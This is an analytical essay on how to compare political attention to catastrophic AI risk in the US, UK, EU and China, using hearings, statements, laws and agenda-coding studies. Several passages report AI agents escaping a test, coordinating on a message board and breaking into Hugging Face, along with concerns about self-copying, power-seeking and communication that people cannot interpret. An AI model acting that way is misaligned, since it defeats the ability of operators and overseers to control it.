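# Comparing political attention to catastrophic AI risk in democracies and one-party states

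## What is being measured, and who decides in each political system

Political attention is the limited time, agenda space and official text that a state's decision-makers give to an issue. Political scientists measure it by counting hearings, speeches, bills, leaders' remarks and other government records. Some people who work on risks from artificial intelligence (AI) use the same method to learn how much governments already do about catastrophic AI risk, and so how much difference one more researcher, official or grant would make. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI. The harm could come from misuse, such as using an AI system to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

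Comparisons of political attention across countries rely on signals, which are observable acts or texts taken as evidence of attention. Each signal comes from a venue, the body or setting that produces it. For example, a US congressional hearing is a signal whose venue is the committee that holds it. Whether that hearing is comparable to a speech by China's leader depends on who controls the agenda in each system and how much they publish.

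### Why attention is scarce

A legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, and a leader has a fixed number of hours. Jonathan Lewallen, writing on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics (2026), calls attention a scarce resource for individuals, institutions and whole political systems. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that lobbyists, agencies, think tanks and academics supply American policymakers with more information than they have the capacity to use. They call the process by which a political system picks some problems for action and leaves others waiting agenda setting.

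Two of their points affect how to interpret counts of political attention. Attending to a problem "almost always consumes precious agenda space", so a warning that would lead to action in a quiet month can be ignored when the agenda is crowded. Governments also respond out of proportion to the evidence, ignoring some problems for years and overreacting to others. A low count for AI risk in a given year may therefore mean that leaders thought the risk was small, or only that a war or budget crisis took up the agenda.

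### AI, AI safety and catastrophic AI risk

A count of political attention also needs a defined subject, and "AI" is too broad. Attention to AI in general includes growth, jobs, schools and public services. Attention to AI safety is narrower, but catastrophic risk is still only a small part of it.

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) has sentences close to all three. In this written statement to Parliament, the UK's Minister for AI responded to incidents over the summer in which AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions.

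- On AI in general, Narayan wrote: "Artificial Intelligence is one of the defining technologies of our age."
- On AI safety, he wrote that "our ability to understand, secure, and control these systems must advance with them".
- Nearest to catastrophic risk is his warning that if capabilities outran the means of controlling them, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security".

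The last of these is a borderline case because Narayan described a possible loss of control but never used the word "catastrophic" or gave a scale for the harm. A Chinese safety framework from September 2024 is more explicit. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework warned that no one could rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. That warning is about catastrophic AI risk on almost any reading.

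The middle category, AI safety, is the most difficult because it is so broad. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, uses the term to cover biased medical tools, cybercrime, engineered viruses and a superintelligence that nobody can control. The category is even wider in Chinese, because anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". China's minister of state security listed six principal risks in an essay on AI in September 2026, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of them was a threat to the security of the political regime. The essay clearly counts as attention to AI anquan, but how much of it counts as attention to catastrophe is a separate question. AFP's account in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, gives a reason for caution, since it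 reports that Chinese policymakers had until then concentrated on nearer problems such as deepfakes and child safety.

Parliaments can talk more about AI without talking more about catastrophic risk. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments and found that attention to AI rose unevenly between 2023 and 2026. Speeches on AI and work, their main interest, also became more common but were still below 1% of all speeches in 2026. The paper did not measure catastrophic risk separately, so its results don't show whether parliaments discussed it more.

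### Neglectedness

Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem, and so how much one more unit adds in proportion. The term comes from a framework for choosing between problems that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 for the research project GiveWell Labs. Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in late 2014, and EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out the three factors, which multiply to give the good that one extra unit of resources does:

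good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra unit)

The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. If a problem already has R units of resources, one more unit raises the total by 100/R percent, so neglectedness is proportional to 1/R. For example:

- A problem receives $10 million a year. Another $1 million is a 10% increase.
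- A problem receives $1 billion a year. Another $1 million is a 0.1% increase.

By this measure the problem with less money is a hundred times more neglected.

The formula is based on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If progress grows with the logarithm of R, the gain from one more unit is proportional to 1/R, so the formula helps show where extra effort would achieve the most.

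80,000 Hours measures existing resources in money, full-time staff and active supporters. Some analysts add political attention, which fits less well for two reasons. First, when a problem receives several kinds of input, 80,000 Hours scores it by whichever is largest on a common scale, and there is no agreed scale for comparing an hour of a president's time with a million dollars. Second, returns to attention may not diminish steadily. Jones and Baumgartner describe long periods in which policy hardly moves, broken by sudden large changes. If AI policy follows that pattern, the tenth hearing might achieve more than the second, and 1/R would be a poor guide to the value of more attention.

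80,000 Hours also insists that importance and neglectedness refer to the same problem, which is easy to get wrong when measuring attention. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, including 10 on catastrophic risk. An analyst who divides the importance of preventing a catastrophe by all 100 hours will make the problem look ten times less neglected than it is, and such errors carry through to any global estimate.

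### Who sets the agenda, who decides and what they publish

In the United States, different people often hold the power to raise an issue and the power to settle it. A congressional committee examines bills and questions witnesses in one area of policy, and its chair largely chooses the subjects of its hearings. Party leaders control which bills reach a vote of the full chamber, and the president signs or vetoes what Congress passes. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, as a subcommittee chair, Hawley was able to hold a hearing at which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo warned of companies racing towards superintelligence. The hearing took place in the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of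 Columbia, and Census (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), so a search for AI hearings by committee name would probably miss it.

Most congressional hearings are open, and committees publish the testimony, but much political attention occurs outside hearings. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a closed bipartisan session on 16 September, with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. Such a session could matter more than a public hearing for senators' understanding of the risk, but a count of hearings would not include it.

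The British government has more control over its parliament's business. It decides how the House of Commons spends most of its time, and with a majority it can usually pass its own bills. Ministers are members of the government who are each responsible to Parliament for an area of policy. Select committees of backbench members can make ministers explain themselves but cannot make them act. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) is a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, to Narayan. She asked him four questions about AI agents that had escaped a test and hacked another company, and four about a possible conflict of interest at a public research funder. She said she would publish her letter and his reply. Narayan made his statement to Parliament three days later and did not mention the letter. The summer's incidents would explain both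 documents, so a researcher who counted them as independent signs of concern would probably be counting one cause twice.

Discussions inside the British cabinet normally stay secret for years, but a prime minister can choose to make some of them public. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He had also asked the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. Without that request, the briefing might have left no public record.

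The European Union divides lawmaking among three institutions. The European Commission, its executive, proposes nearly all laws. The elected European Parliament amends and adopts them together with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states' governments. When the Parliament and the Council disagree, they usually agree on a common text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that includes the Commission. Parliamentary committees broadcast most of their meetings, and ministers must debate and vote on draft laws in public, but national officials do much of the Council's detailed bargaining in private beforehand. The public record is therefore fullest at the start and end of a law's life, and it may omit a concern that one government raised in between and then traded away.

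China's Communist Party sets the main priorities, and state bodies turn them into rules. The Central Committee, a body of several hundred full and alternate members that usually meets about once a year, adopts the Party's most important decisions. Between those meetings, the Politburo, about two dozen senior leaders under the General Secretary, directs policy. The State Council, the central government headed by the premier, leads the ministries and issues regulations. The National People's Congress, the legislature, has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets in full once a year. Its standing committee passes most laws between those sessions.

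Outsiders see little of how these bodies reach a decision. For many meetings the only public record is a readout, an official summary that leaves out disagreement and often most of the discussion. The official texts on loss of control come from several ranks at once. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the 2024 framework and in 2025 released an expanded version with a principle of preventing loss of control. In May 2026, The Straits Times reports, it issued joint guidelines on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Xi Jinping, the General Secretary and president, told a conference in Shanghai that July that AI must always remain under human control. That remark is part of one of the four points in Beijing Review's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), the state news agency's summary of the speech.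 The other three concern open innovation, cultural diversity and global cooperation. A sentence from Xi carries far more authority than one from a regulator, but the regulator's guidelines set out what developers have to do.

### How equal counts arise from unequal attention

Suppose a researcher finds six public records on catastrophic AI risk in each of two countries. The number in each case is a product of three things:

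records found = agenda capacity × share of the agenda given to the issue × share of those items that become public

Agenda capacity is the number of items a venue can take up in a period. In a hypothetical example, a legislature holds 1,000 hearings a year, devotes 0.6% of them to catastrophic AI risk, and publishes them all, which produces six public records. A leadership body takes up 40 items in the same year, devotes 30% of them to the issue, and publishes half of those, which also produces six. A ranking based on raw counts would rate the two countries equally, even though the second body devoted fifty times as large a share of its agenda to the issue.

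Only the middle term resembles interest, and institutional habit affects even that. Chueri and Törnberg found that opposition parties are more inclined to describe AI as a threat to work, and governing parties to describe it as an opportunity, after controlling for party family, country and year. Their data concern jobs, so the pattern may not hold for catastrophic risk. If it does, parliaments with a real opposition will produce some alarmed speeches simply because opposition parties are expected to criticise the government. China's National People's Congress has no opposition to make such speeches.

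Jones and Baumgartner "strongly suspect" that pluralist systems generate more information than hierarchical ones, partly because committees with overlapping territory break each other's monopolies. Their evidence comes from the US Congress, and applying it to a one-party state is a guess, though a reasonable one. If the guess is right, Washington produces more documents than Beijing on almost any subject, even when both governments give it the same share of their time. Leaks and reporting widen the gap. Journalists knew about the private Senate briefing six days before its planned date, while a closed discussion of the same risk among China's leaders might leave a single line in a readout, or no record.

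## Choosing signals that do the same job in each system

The easiest way to compare countries is to pick one signal that they all seem to produce and count it everywhere. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) did this for its annual report, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), by searching the published proceedings of legislatures in 75 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. It counted 1,889 mentions in 2024, 21.3% more than in 2023. Spain came first with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. A session counted as one mention even if several speakers brought up AI.

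These figures cover AI of every kind. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) printed a sample of the mentions behind an earlier count, including one from a Zambian minister describing a plan to forecast seasonal weather with AI. That remark counted as much as a debate on losing control of AI systems would have. Even as a measure of attention to AI in general, the count works poorly for some countries, especially China.

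### One count for every legislature

China is among the 75, but the National People's Congress publishes no full proceedings. The researchers instead searched one document a year, the Report on the Work of the Government, which the premier delivers at the annual session. If each report counts as one session, China can score at most one mention a year, however much of the report discusses AI. Its maximum for 2016–24 would be nine, while Spain's total for those years was 1,200.

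Stanford HAI left Vietnam and Cuba, two other one-party states, out of its search of debates because it could not search their records, although it did search their laws. An analyst can see that gap and treat the two countries as unknown. China's figure is more misleading because it looks like every other country's, and only a footnote in the appendix explains the difference. In the same edition, Stanford HAI also plotted mentions of AI against AI laws for selected countries, including China, whose position on the chart depends on nine documents, and found that more debate generally goes with more legislation.

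The count is unreliable even for comparing two democracies. Each edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index gives a running total from 2016, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) was the last before the method changed.

| Edition | Years covered | United Kingdom | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2016–22 | 1,092 | 832 | 626 |
| 2024 | 2016–23 | 1,490 | 886 | 868 |
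| 2025 | 2016–24 | 710 | 1,200 | 659 or fewer |

Britain's total fell by more than half between the 2024 and 2025 editions, even though an extra year should have raised it. Spain took first place, although nothing in either parliament's past had changed.

Stanford HAI says that it "slightly adjusted" its method, and the one change it describes is counting by session. This would reduce the total most where the old search had picked up each speech separately. Spain seems to have lost nothing, since its 886 mentions up to 2023 and 314 in 2024 add up to exactly 1,200. Australia came third in 2024 with 123 mentions, so Britain had at most that many. Britain's recounted total for 2016–23 must therefore be between 587 and 710, down from 1,490. The old search may have returned single speeches in Britain and whole sessions in Spain. This is a guess, however, and Stanford HAI's 2023 edition had already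 described its figures as numbers of proceedings. Counting by session probably explains some of the fall, but perhaps not all of it.

Counts of laws are no more consistent. Up to 2025, the AI Index counted every national law whose text contained the words "artificial intelligence". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead used data from the monitoring project Digital Policy Alert and covered only G20 members.

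| Country | 2016–22 (2023 edition) | 2016–24 (2025 edition) | 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Russia | 9 | 20 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The 2025 edition lists seven AI-related laws that Russia passed in 2024 alone, more than any other country. The 2026 edition lists five for the whole decade. The older method included laws that barely concern AI. Of the 28 laws Stanford HAI found for 2023, it rated two as highly relevant and 18 as moderately relevant. The other eight mention AI only in passing. But a stricter definition can't fully explain the change, because the totals for Japan and South Korea rose.

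### What a count of laws leaves out

Most of China's AI rules come from ministries and regulators, so its totals of four laws and one law understate how much it has regulated AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a tracker run by the world organisation of national parliaments, describes the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, as China's comprehensive framework on the subject, but calls them an administrative guideline rather than a formal legislative act. The word "guideline" understates their force, because companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have to comply and regulators can penalise those that do not. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023) are also binding.

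Stanford HAI's 2026 edition lists one such rule, China's mandatory labelling of AI-generated content, finalised in March 2025, among the year's major policy events. However, its count of laws covers only those passed by legislatures. Stanford HAI has a separate series for US federal regulations, which numbered 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, but no matching series for China. Its figures therefore include agency rules only for the United States.

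Counting national laws creates a similar problem in the European Union. Germany has four AI laws in the 2025 edition, the same number as China, but that total leaves out the EU's AI Act, which applies in every member state. The Inter-Parliamentary Union points out that the Act reduces the need for national legislation, so a German parliament that passes few AI laws may be leaving the matter to the EU.

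A researcher studying catastrophic risk who looked only at legislation would miss both China's 2024 safety framework and its 2026 guidelines on AI agents.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker avoids some of these difficulties by describing what parliaments do instead of counting it. It covers 68 countries, and its staff were still updating it monthly in May 2026. Its entries show that an Australian Senate committee held six public hearings and recommended new laws on high-risk AI, while the assembly in Burkina Faso asked a minister to explain the country's progress, though a count might give each country one point. The tracker still starts from parliaments, and its entry for China is mostly about the annual session of March 2025, where the premier promoted AI as a source of growth and some delegates called for rules on deepfakes. It also doesn't separate catastrophic risk from other subjects.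 The bills it lists for Argentina and Belgium in 2026, and a new law in Cyprus, concern deepfakes or the protection of children.

### Functional equivalence

These counts use the same kind of signal in every country, even though its job varies between countries. Political scientists faced the same problem when they began comparing democracies with communist and newly independent states. They usually address it through functional equivalence, which two different signals have when they do the same job in their own political systems.

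In *The Logic of Comparative Social Inquiry* (1970), Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune set out a way to find signals that do the same job in different countries. They distinguished common indicators, which a researcher can use in every country, from system-specific indicators, which work only in some. A researcher starts with the available common indicators, then adds local ones that correlate with them within each country. The local indicators don't have to resemble each other across countries. Suppose leaders' major speeches are a tolerable common indicator of attention. If American presidents speak more about a subject in years when congressional committees hold more hearings on it, hearings are a plausible local indicator for the United States. Politburo study sessions are a plausible one for China if its leaders speak more about a subject in years when the Politburo studies it.

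Giovanni Sartori's "Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics" (1970) describes the opposite mistake, conceptual stretching, which is applying a concept to new cases without dropping any of its defining features. "Legislative debate" normally implies members who can disagree with the government and with each other, so the AI Index stretched the term when it used the premier's report, a prepared text from the executive, as China's entry. Sartori's remedy was to move up a "ladder of abstraction", dropping features until the concept fits all the cases. "Congressional hearing" could become "an occasion on which decision-makers take expert advice on a subject they have chosen", which also covers a study session. But dropping too many features leaves something like "official text that mentions AI", which fits every country and barely distinguishes between them.

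Robert Adcock and David Collier's "Measurement Validity" (2001) helps to locate the error by separating four levels: a broad background concept, the specific version of it that a researcher adopts, the indicators, and the scores that each case receives. Here the background concept is political attention, and the specific version could be the share of top decision-makers' time that goes to catastrophic AI risk. Even if a researcher searches the right document correctly and gets China's score right, the indicator may still be a bad one, and more careful counting won't fix that.

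One weakness of functional equivalence is that it gives the researcher a lot of freedom. Someone who expects Beijing to care about AI risk can keep adding Chinese signals until the two countries look equally attentive, and someone with the opposite expectation can stop early. Signals also do more than one job. A hearing can inform senators, embarrass a company, build support for a bill and get its chair on television, and China may have an equivalent that does the first job but none that does the last. The best protection is probably to state in advance which job matters, choose the signals before looking at any data on AI, and test the pairing on another subject, such as pandemics or financial crises, where more is known about what each government did.

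### Four questions to ask of any signal

A comparison of neglectedness needs signals that people who can act are giving the risk some of their scarce attention. Four questions help to establish whether a signal shows this.

1. Who controls the signal? The person who picks the subject is the one whose attention it records.
2. How scarce is the slot? A subject that takes one of ten places has displaced more than a subject that takes one of a thousand.
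3. What does the signal oblige officials to do? Some texts start work in a ministry the next day, and others require nothing.
4. Does the record appear regardless of its content? If so, silence is informative.

| Signal | Who controls it | How scarce the slot is | What it obliges officials to do | Published regardless of content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional hearing | Mostly the committee or subcommittee chair | Not very: Congress holds more than a thousand a year | Nothing directly, though officials who testify must answer questions | Usually, apart from closed sessions |
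| British ministerial statement | The minister, within the government's agreed line | Not very, if written: it takes up no debating time | The minister has to answer to Parliament for it | Yes once made, but the minister decides whether to make it |
| EU negotiating position | The Commission picks the subject; the Parliament and the member governments settle their own positions | Scarce: normally one from each of the two for each law | Negotiators start from it, but the final law can differ | Mostly, though later bargaining is private |
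| Politburo study session | The General Secretary and the top leadership | Very: roughly one a month, or fewer | No legal duty, but officials are expected to follow the line it sets | No: the leadership decides what goes into the readout |
| Major Party document | The top leadership, through a drafting group | The document is very scarce, but a single text may cover hundreds of subjects | Party bodies and ministries must carry it out, often through plans of their own | No: some documents circulate only inside the Party |

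The table gives reason for caution in pairing a hearing with a study session, even though politicians listen to experts in both. Any one of dozens of chairs can call a hearing, as Senator Hawley did on superintelligence. A study session takes up the time of the people who run the country. In who controls it and how scarce it is, it is closer to a meeting that a president or prime minister chairs in person, such as Andy Burnham's cabinet committee on AI. Hearings and study sessions are more alike in what they oblige officials to do, because neither creates a legal duty, although a Chinese official would be unwise to ignore the General Secretary's remarks.

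The answers also depend on how finely a researcher divides a signal. A Central Committee decision looks extremely scarce because it comes about once a year, but one sentence on AI among several hundred on other subjects displaces much less than a whole study session would. The researcher has to choose the document, the section or the sentence as the unit and use it in every country. Britain's fall from 1,490 mentions to 710 illustrates what can happen when the unit isn't kept constant.

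The question about publication determines what a zero means. Suppose a leadership body publishes a record of each discussion with probability q, whatever was said. The chance that n discussions leave no public trace is then:

chance of no record = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a discussion leaves a record, is 0.5, a single discussion leaves no record half the time, and three discussions leave none 12.5% of the time. Finding no record is therefore only weak evidence that leaders never discussed the subject, but it is stronger evidence that they didn't discuss it often. If leaders are more likely to withhold alarming discussions, q is lower for alarming subjects, and the formula will make a researcher too confident that no discussion took place. Leaders may well withhold discussions of catastrophic AI risk for this reason, since the subject touches on weapons, intelligence and China's rivalry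 with the United States.

By these standards the premier's annual report is a better signal than its use in the AI Index suggests. The top leadership decides what goes into it, there is only one a year, ministries take their targets from it, and the government publishes it whether or not it mentions AI. Its proper counterparts are other annual statements of a government's programme, such as the King's Speech in Britain, the US president's State of the Union address and the speech that the president of the European Commission gives each September. A researcher could compare the share of each text that deals with AI, or with its dangers. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the 2025 report treated AI as a key sector for innovation and industry, so China would probably score high on attention to AI in general but could score much lower on attention to catastrophic risk.

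Some signals will have no equivalent in the other system. For example, nothing in the Chinese system does quite the same job as a British select committee. It is better to leave such a signal out of the comparison, or use it only to track changes within Britain over time, than to match it with a Chinese institution because both are called committees.

### What happens when researchers code authoritarian agendas

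The Comparative Agendas Project, which grew out of work on American politics by Jones and Baumgartner, tracks political attention across countries. Its teams assign each hearing, law, speech or other record to one of about twenty major topics, such as health or defence, using the same codes in every country. They measure attention to a topic by the share of items assigned to it. *The Rhythm of Government* (Yang and Zhou, 2024) reports that by early 2024 the project had data for more than twenty countries, but none yet for China. The project's website still lists China and Russia as projects in development. A notice there, *Policy Punctuations in China* (2023), points to an article by Xiaolei Qin and Jing Huang that describes some of the data the Chinese team uses.

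Much of this work tests punctuated equilibrium, the theory behind the long quiet periods and sudden changes that Jones and Baumgartner describe. Yearly changes in attention have a leptokurtic distribution, with a tall peak around zero and long tails on both sides. This means there are many tiny changes and more huge ones than a normal distribution would produce. The usual explanation is that democratic institutions let minorities block change until enough pressure builds to overcome them.

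Two studies argue that authoritarian governments adjust less smoothly than democracies, even though fewer people can stop their leaders. If they are right, obstruction is not the only cause of uneven adjustment. Lam and Chan (2015), in *How Authoritarianism Intensifies Punctuated Equilibrium*, noted that all the evidence for the theory came from democracies. They studied Hong Kong, which had neither full democracy nor a ruling party of its own, and concluded that authoritarian rule makes the bursts stronger. In *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, Kwan Nok Chan and Shuang Zhao (2016) studied mainland China and emphasized that leaders who do not face competitive elections or a free press hear less about problems, so they can overlook one for years and then respond to it all at once. This fits Jones and Baumgartner's suspicion about hierarchical systems.

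Chen and Thomson (2023), in *Policy Punctuations and Issue Diversity on the Chinese Government Agenda, 1949-2022*, coded all of China's five-year plans and national laws over those seven decades with the Comparative Agendas scheme. They too found long stability broken by large shifts, especially when the leadership changed. To measure how widely attention was spread, they used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

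Here pᵢ is the share of attention that topic i receives. If a government gives all its attention to one topic, H is 0. If it divides its attention equally among twenty topics, H is ln 20, or about 3.0. If half goes to the economy and the other nineteen topics share the rest equally, H is about 2.2. Chen and Thomson found that China's agenda became more diverse over time and attributed this to economic growth, the spread of markets and modernisation. Their conference abstract gives no figures for the size of the change.

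Yang and Zhou chose a different signal, executive meetings. They coded 2,840 meetings of the central and provincial governments and found that the central government concentrated mainly on the economy and that its attention was less stable than that of the provinces. Provincial governments covered a broad range of subjects and showed more interest in the environment and in how their own organisations worked. Attention in the central government was about as concentrated as in Britain and Australia. This is encouraging for comparing shares of an agenda across these systems, because a 5% share would mean something quite different in China than in Britain if China's government had put nearly everything into one or two topics.

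These studies measure different things and could lead a researcher to different conclusions about China. Laws and five-year plans are slow, formal texts that have to cover most areas of government, while executive meetings deal with current business. The central meetings may also be a poor guide to the Party leadership's priorities, because the premier chairs them and the Politburo has a separate agenda. Before using either source to study AI, a researcher would want to know which one included past technological risks, and how soon.

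Yang and Zhou also found that provincial governments follow the central government. Each additional central mention of a policy area was associated with about 0.11 more mentions by a provincial government in one model, and about 1.9% more in another. The effect on a single province is small, but China has more than thirty provincial-level governments. If the central government took up AI risk and the provinces repeated the message, a researcher who added up all the documents would count one decision many times. Counting only the central signal is safer for a national total, and the provincial documents can be treated as evidence that the message was passed down.

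If authoritarian agendas really do move in larger jumps, a comparison based on one year will often overstate or understate China's attention to catastrophic AI risk. For example, a parliament could give the risk 1% of its agenda every year for five years, while a leadership body gives it nothing for four years and 5% in the fifth. Both average 1%, but the leadership body would appear to ignore the risk in any of the first four years and to be five times as concerned as the parliament in the fifth. Averaging over several years would be better, but there are few years to average because serious official attention to the risk is so recent.

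None of this work provides a ready-made measure of political attention to catastrophic AI risk. The AI Index and the Inter-Parliamentary Union cover AI as a whole, and the Comparative Agendas codes predate the subject. Under those codes, a hearing on AI and engineered viruses could be filed under health, defence or technology, depending on what the witnesses discussed most. A researcher would have to recode the original documents. The existing agenda data would still be a useful check, because it shows what share of each venue's agenda goes to technology or defence in a normal year.

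## Reading hearings, ministerial statements and EU negotiating positions

Hearings, ministerial statements and negotiating positions usually leave long public records, so a researcher can estimate how much of each one concerned catastrophic AI risk. The share is often smaller than the title suggests. But the records leave out a lot, because officials in Washington, London and Brussels, like those in one-party states, do much of their business in private.

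### Congressional hearings are cheap

The chair of a committee or subcommittee chooses a hearing's subject, sets the date and picks most of the witnesses, and the minority party normally picks the rest. Witnesses submit written testimony, speak for about five minutes each and then take questions from members in turn. No vote has to follow, so a chair can hold a hearing on a subject that party leaders would rather avoid. Senator Hawley did so on 30 September 2026, when his call for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

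Hearings take little effort to hold, which also makes them useful for publicity. Hawley announced a bill on AI companies' liability the day before his hearing and promoted it from the chair. He also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify, and the company replied that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. After an earlier hearing about chatbots, his office's press release *ICYMI* carried the headline "Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children". He may be sincere about the danger, but chairs have a reason to hold more hearings on whatever is already in the news, so the number of hearings partly measures press coverage.

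Stanford HAI measures congressional attention by counting the witnesses at AI-related hearings. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The mix of witnesses also changed:

| Witnesses | 115th Congress (2017–18) | 119th Congress (2025 only) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Other, including nonprofits | 26% | 38% |

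Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses in the current Congress, although its chart puts the mixed "other" group one point higher. The boundary between the two groups is unclear. Chris Meserole, who testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026, runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Coders could disagree about whether to count him as industry or "other".

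The bigger problem is that Stanford HAI has no category for catastrophic risk. It sorts witnesses into 12 areas, such as energy, health, and national security and defence. General AI governance drew the most witnesses from 2017 to 2025, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. As with the Comparative Agendas codes, testimony about engineered viruses or loss of control could be filed under any of several areas. The twentyfold rise since 2017 therefore doesn't show whether Congress heard more about catastrophe. To find out, a researcher has to go through the hearings.

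### What members of Congress talked about

In June 2025 the House select committee on competition with China's Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government, then played a clip from *The Matrix*. In the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he describes "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". A text search for loss of control would find that sentence but wouldn't show that the hearing was mostly about something else. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator thezvi praised a Republican's question about automated AI research taking the country by surprise, but thought there was far too much obsession with beating China.

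Six months later, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity. Few hearing titles come closer to catastrophic misuse. The chair, John Joyce, a physician, first described AI's promise for patient care, then asked whether existing safeguards were adequate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) also quotes Dan Crenshaw as saying that members had talked a lot about "all sorts of scary things" and asking about the good parts. His complaint is indirect evidence that the dangers had taken up much of the session. However, the quotations come from a press release, and the majority's staff chose which ones to include.

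A transcript lets a researcher measure how much of a statement concerns each risk. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains the transcript of a hearing on 4 June 2026, shortly before the summer's break-ins. The chair, Andy Ogles, gave an opening statement of about 825 words. Five sentences, or about 12% of the words, concerned AI models helping someone to build a biological weapon. Including his sentence about a Chinese attacker using AI against power and water systems raises the share to about 16%. He said nothing about people losing control of AI systems. Most of the statement dealt with software flaws and the spread of Chinese models, so a coder who read only the bioweapons passage would get the wrong impression of it.

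Hawley's September hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026), came after the break-ins and was much more directly about control. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described how OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking abilities. Some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony and several of the exchanges that followed.

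Together, Roll Call and Liu covered remarks by eight senators. The table below sorts these remarks in two ways. The strict reading includes only remarks about loss of control as a general danger or about mass harm. The broad reading also includes remarks about making companies control their agents or take responsibility for them.

| Senator | Main points reported | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
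| Hawley (R) | Making companies liable for damage by their agents | No | Yes |
| Kim (D) | Mandatory rules instead of voluntary promises; incidents that never become public | No | Yes |
| Blumenthal (D) | A bill to test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Gallego (D) | Whether China would really tolerate rogue agents; AI communication that people can't interpret | Yes | Yes |
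| Peters (D) | Losing ground to China if the United States slows down | No | No |
| Ernst (R) | Better safeguards, but no pause while China continues | No | No |
| Scott (R) | Competing with the Chinese Communist Party | No | No |
| Moody (R) | Fraud, harm to children, incident reporting | No | No |

Two of the eight raised catastrophic risk on the strict reading, and four did on the broad reading. Gallego is a borderline case because he asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer follow, but did not ask what might happen next. Without him, the strict count falls to one. Four of the eight, including Gallego, talked about China.

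These percentages are based on the number of people rather than minutes, and reporters leave out dull exchanges, so timing each exchange on the video would be more accurate. But the rough count is enough to show how much the choice of unit matters. Three of the five witnesses (Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, and Kokotajlo) work mainly on AI systems that escape human control, so a count of witnesses gives 60%. The other two were a law professor and an executive from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Stanford HAI has no category for AI escaping human control, so the whole hearing would probably count as national security.

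Members' questions are a better guide to what they care about than the witness list, which shows what the chair wanted them to hear. Kokotajlo told the subcommittee there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would fully automate their own research by the end of 2028, but Peters and Ernst were more concerned with whether stricter rules would let China get ahead.

Written testimony can also inflate counts. Kokotajlo's five-minute talk and his full submission are separate texts, and Painter's submission also appears on METR's website as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). A search that returns all of these will count each man more than once. It is safer to count the hearing once and use the submissions only to work out what it was about.

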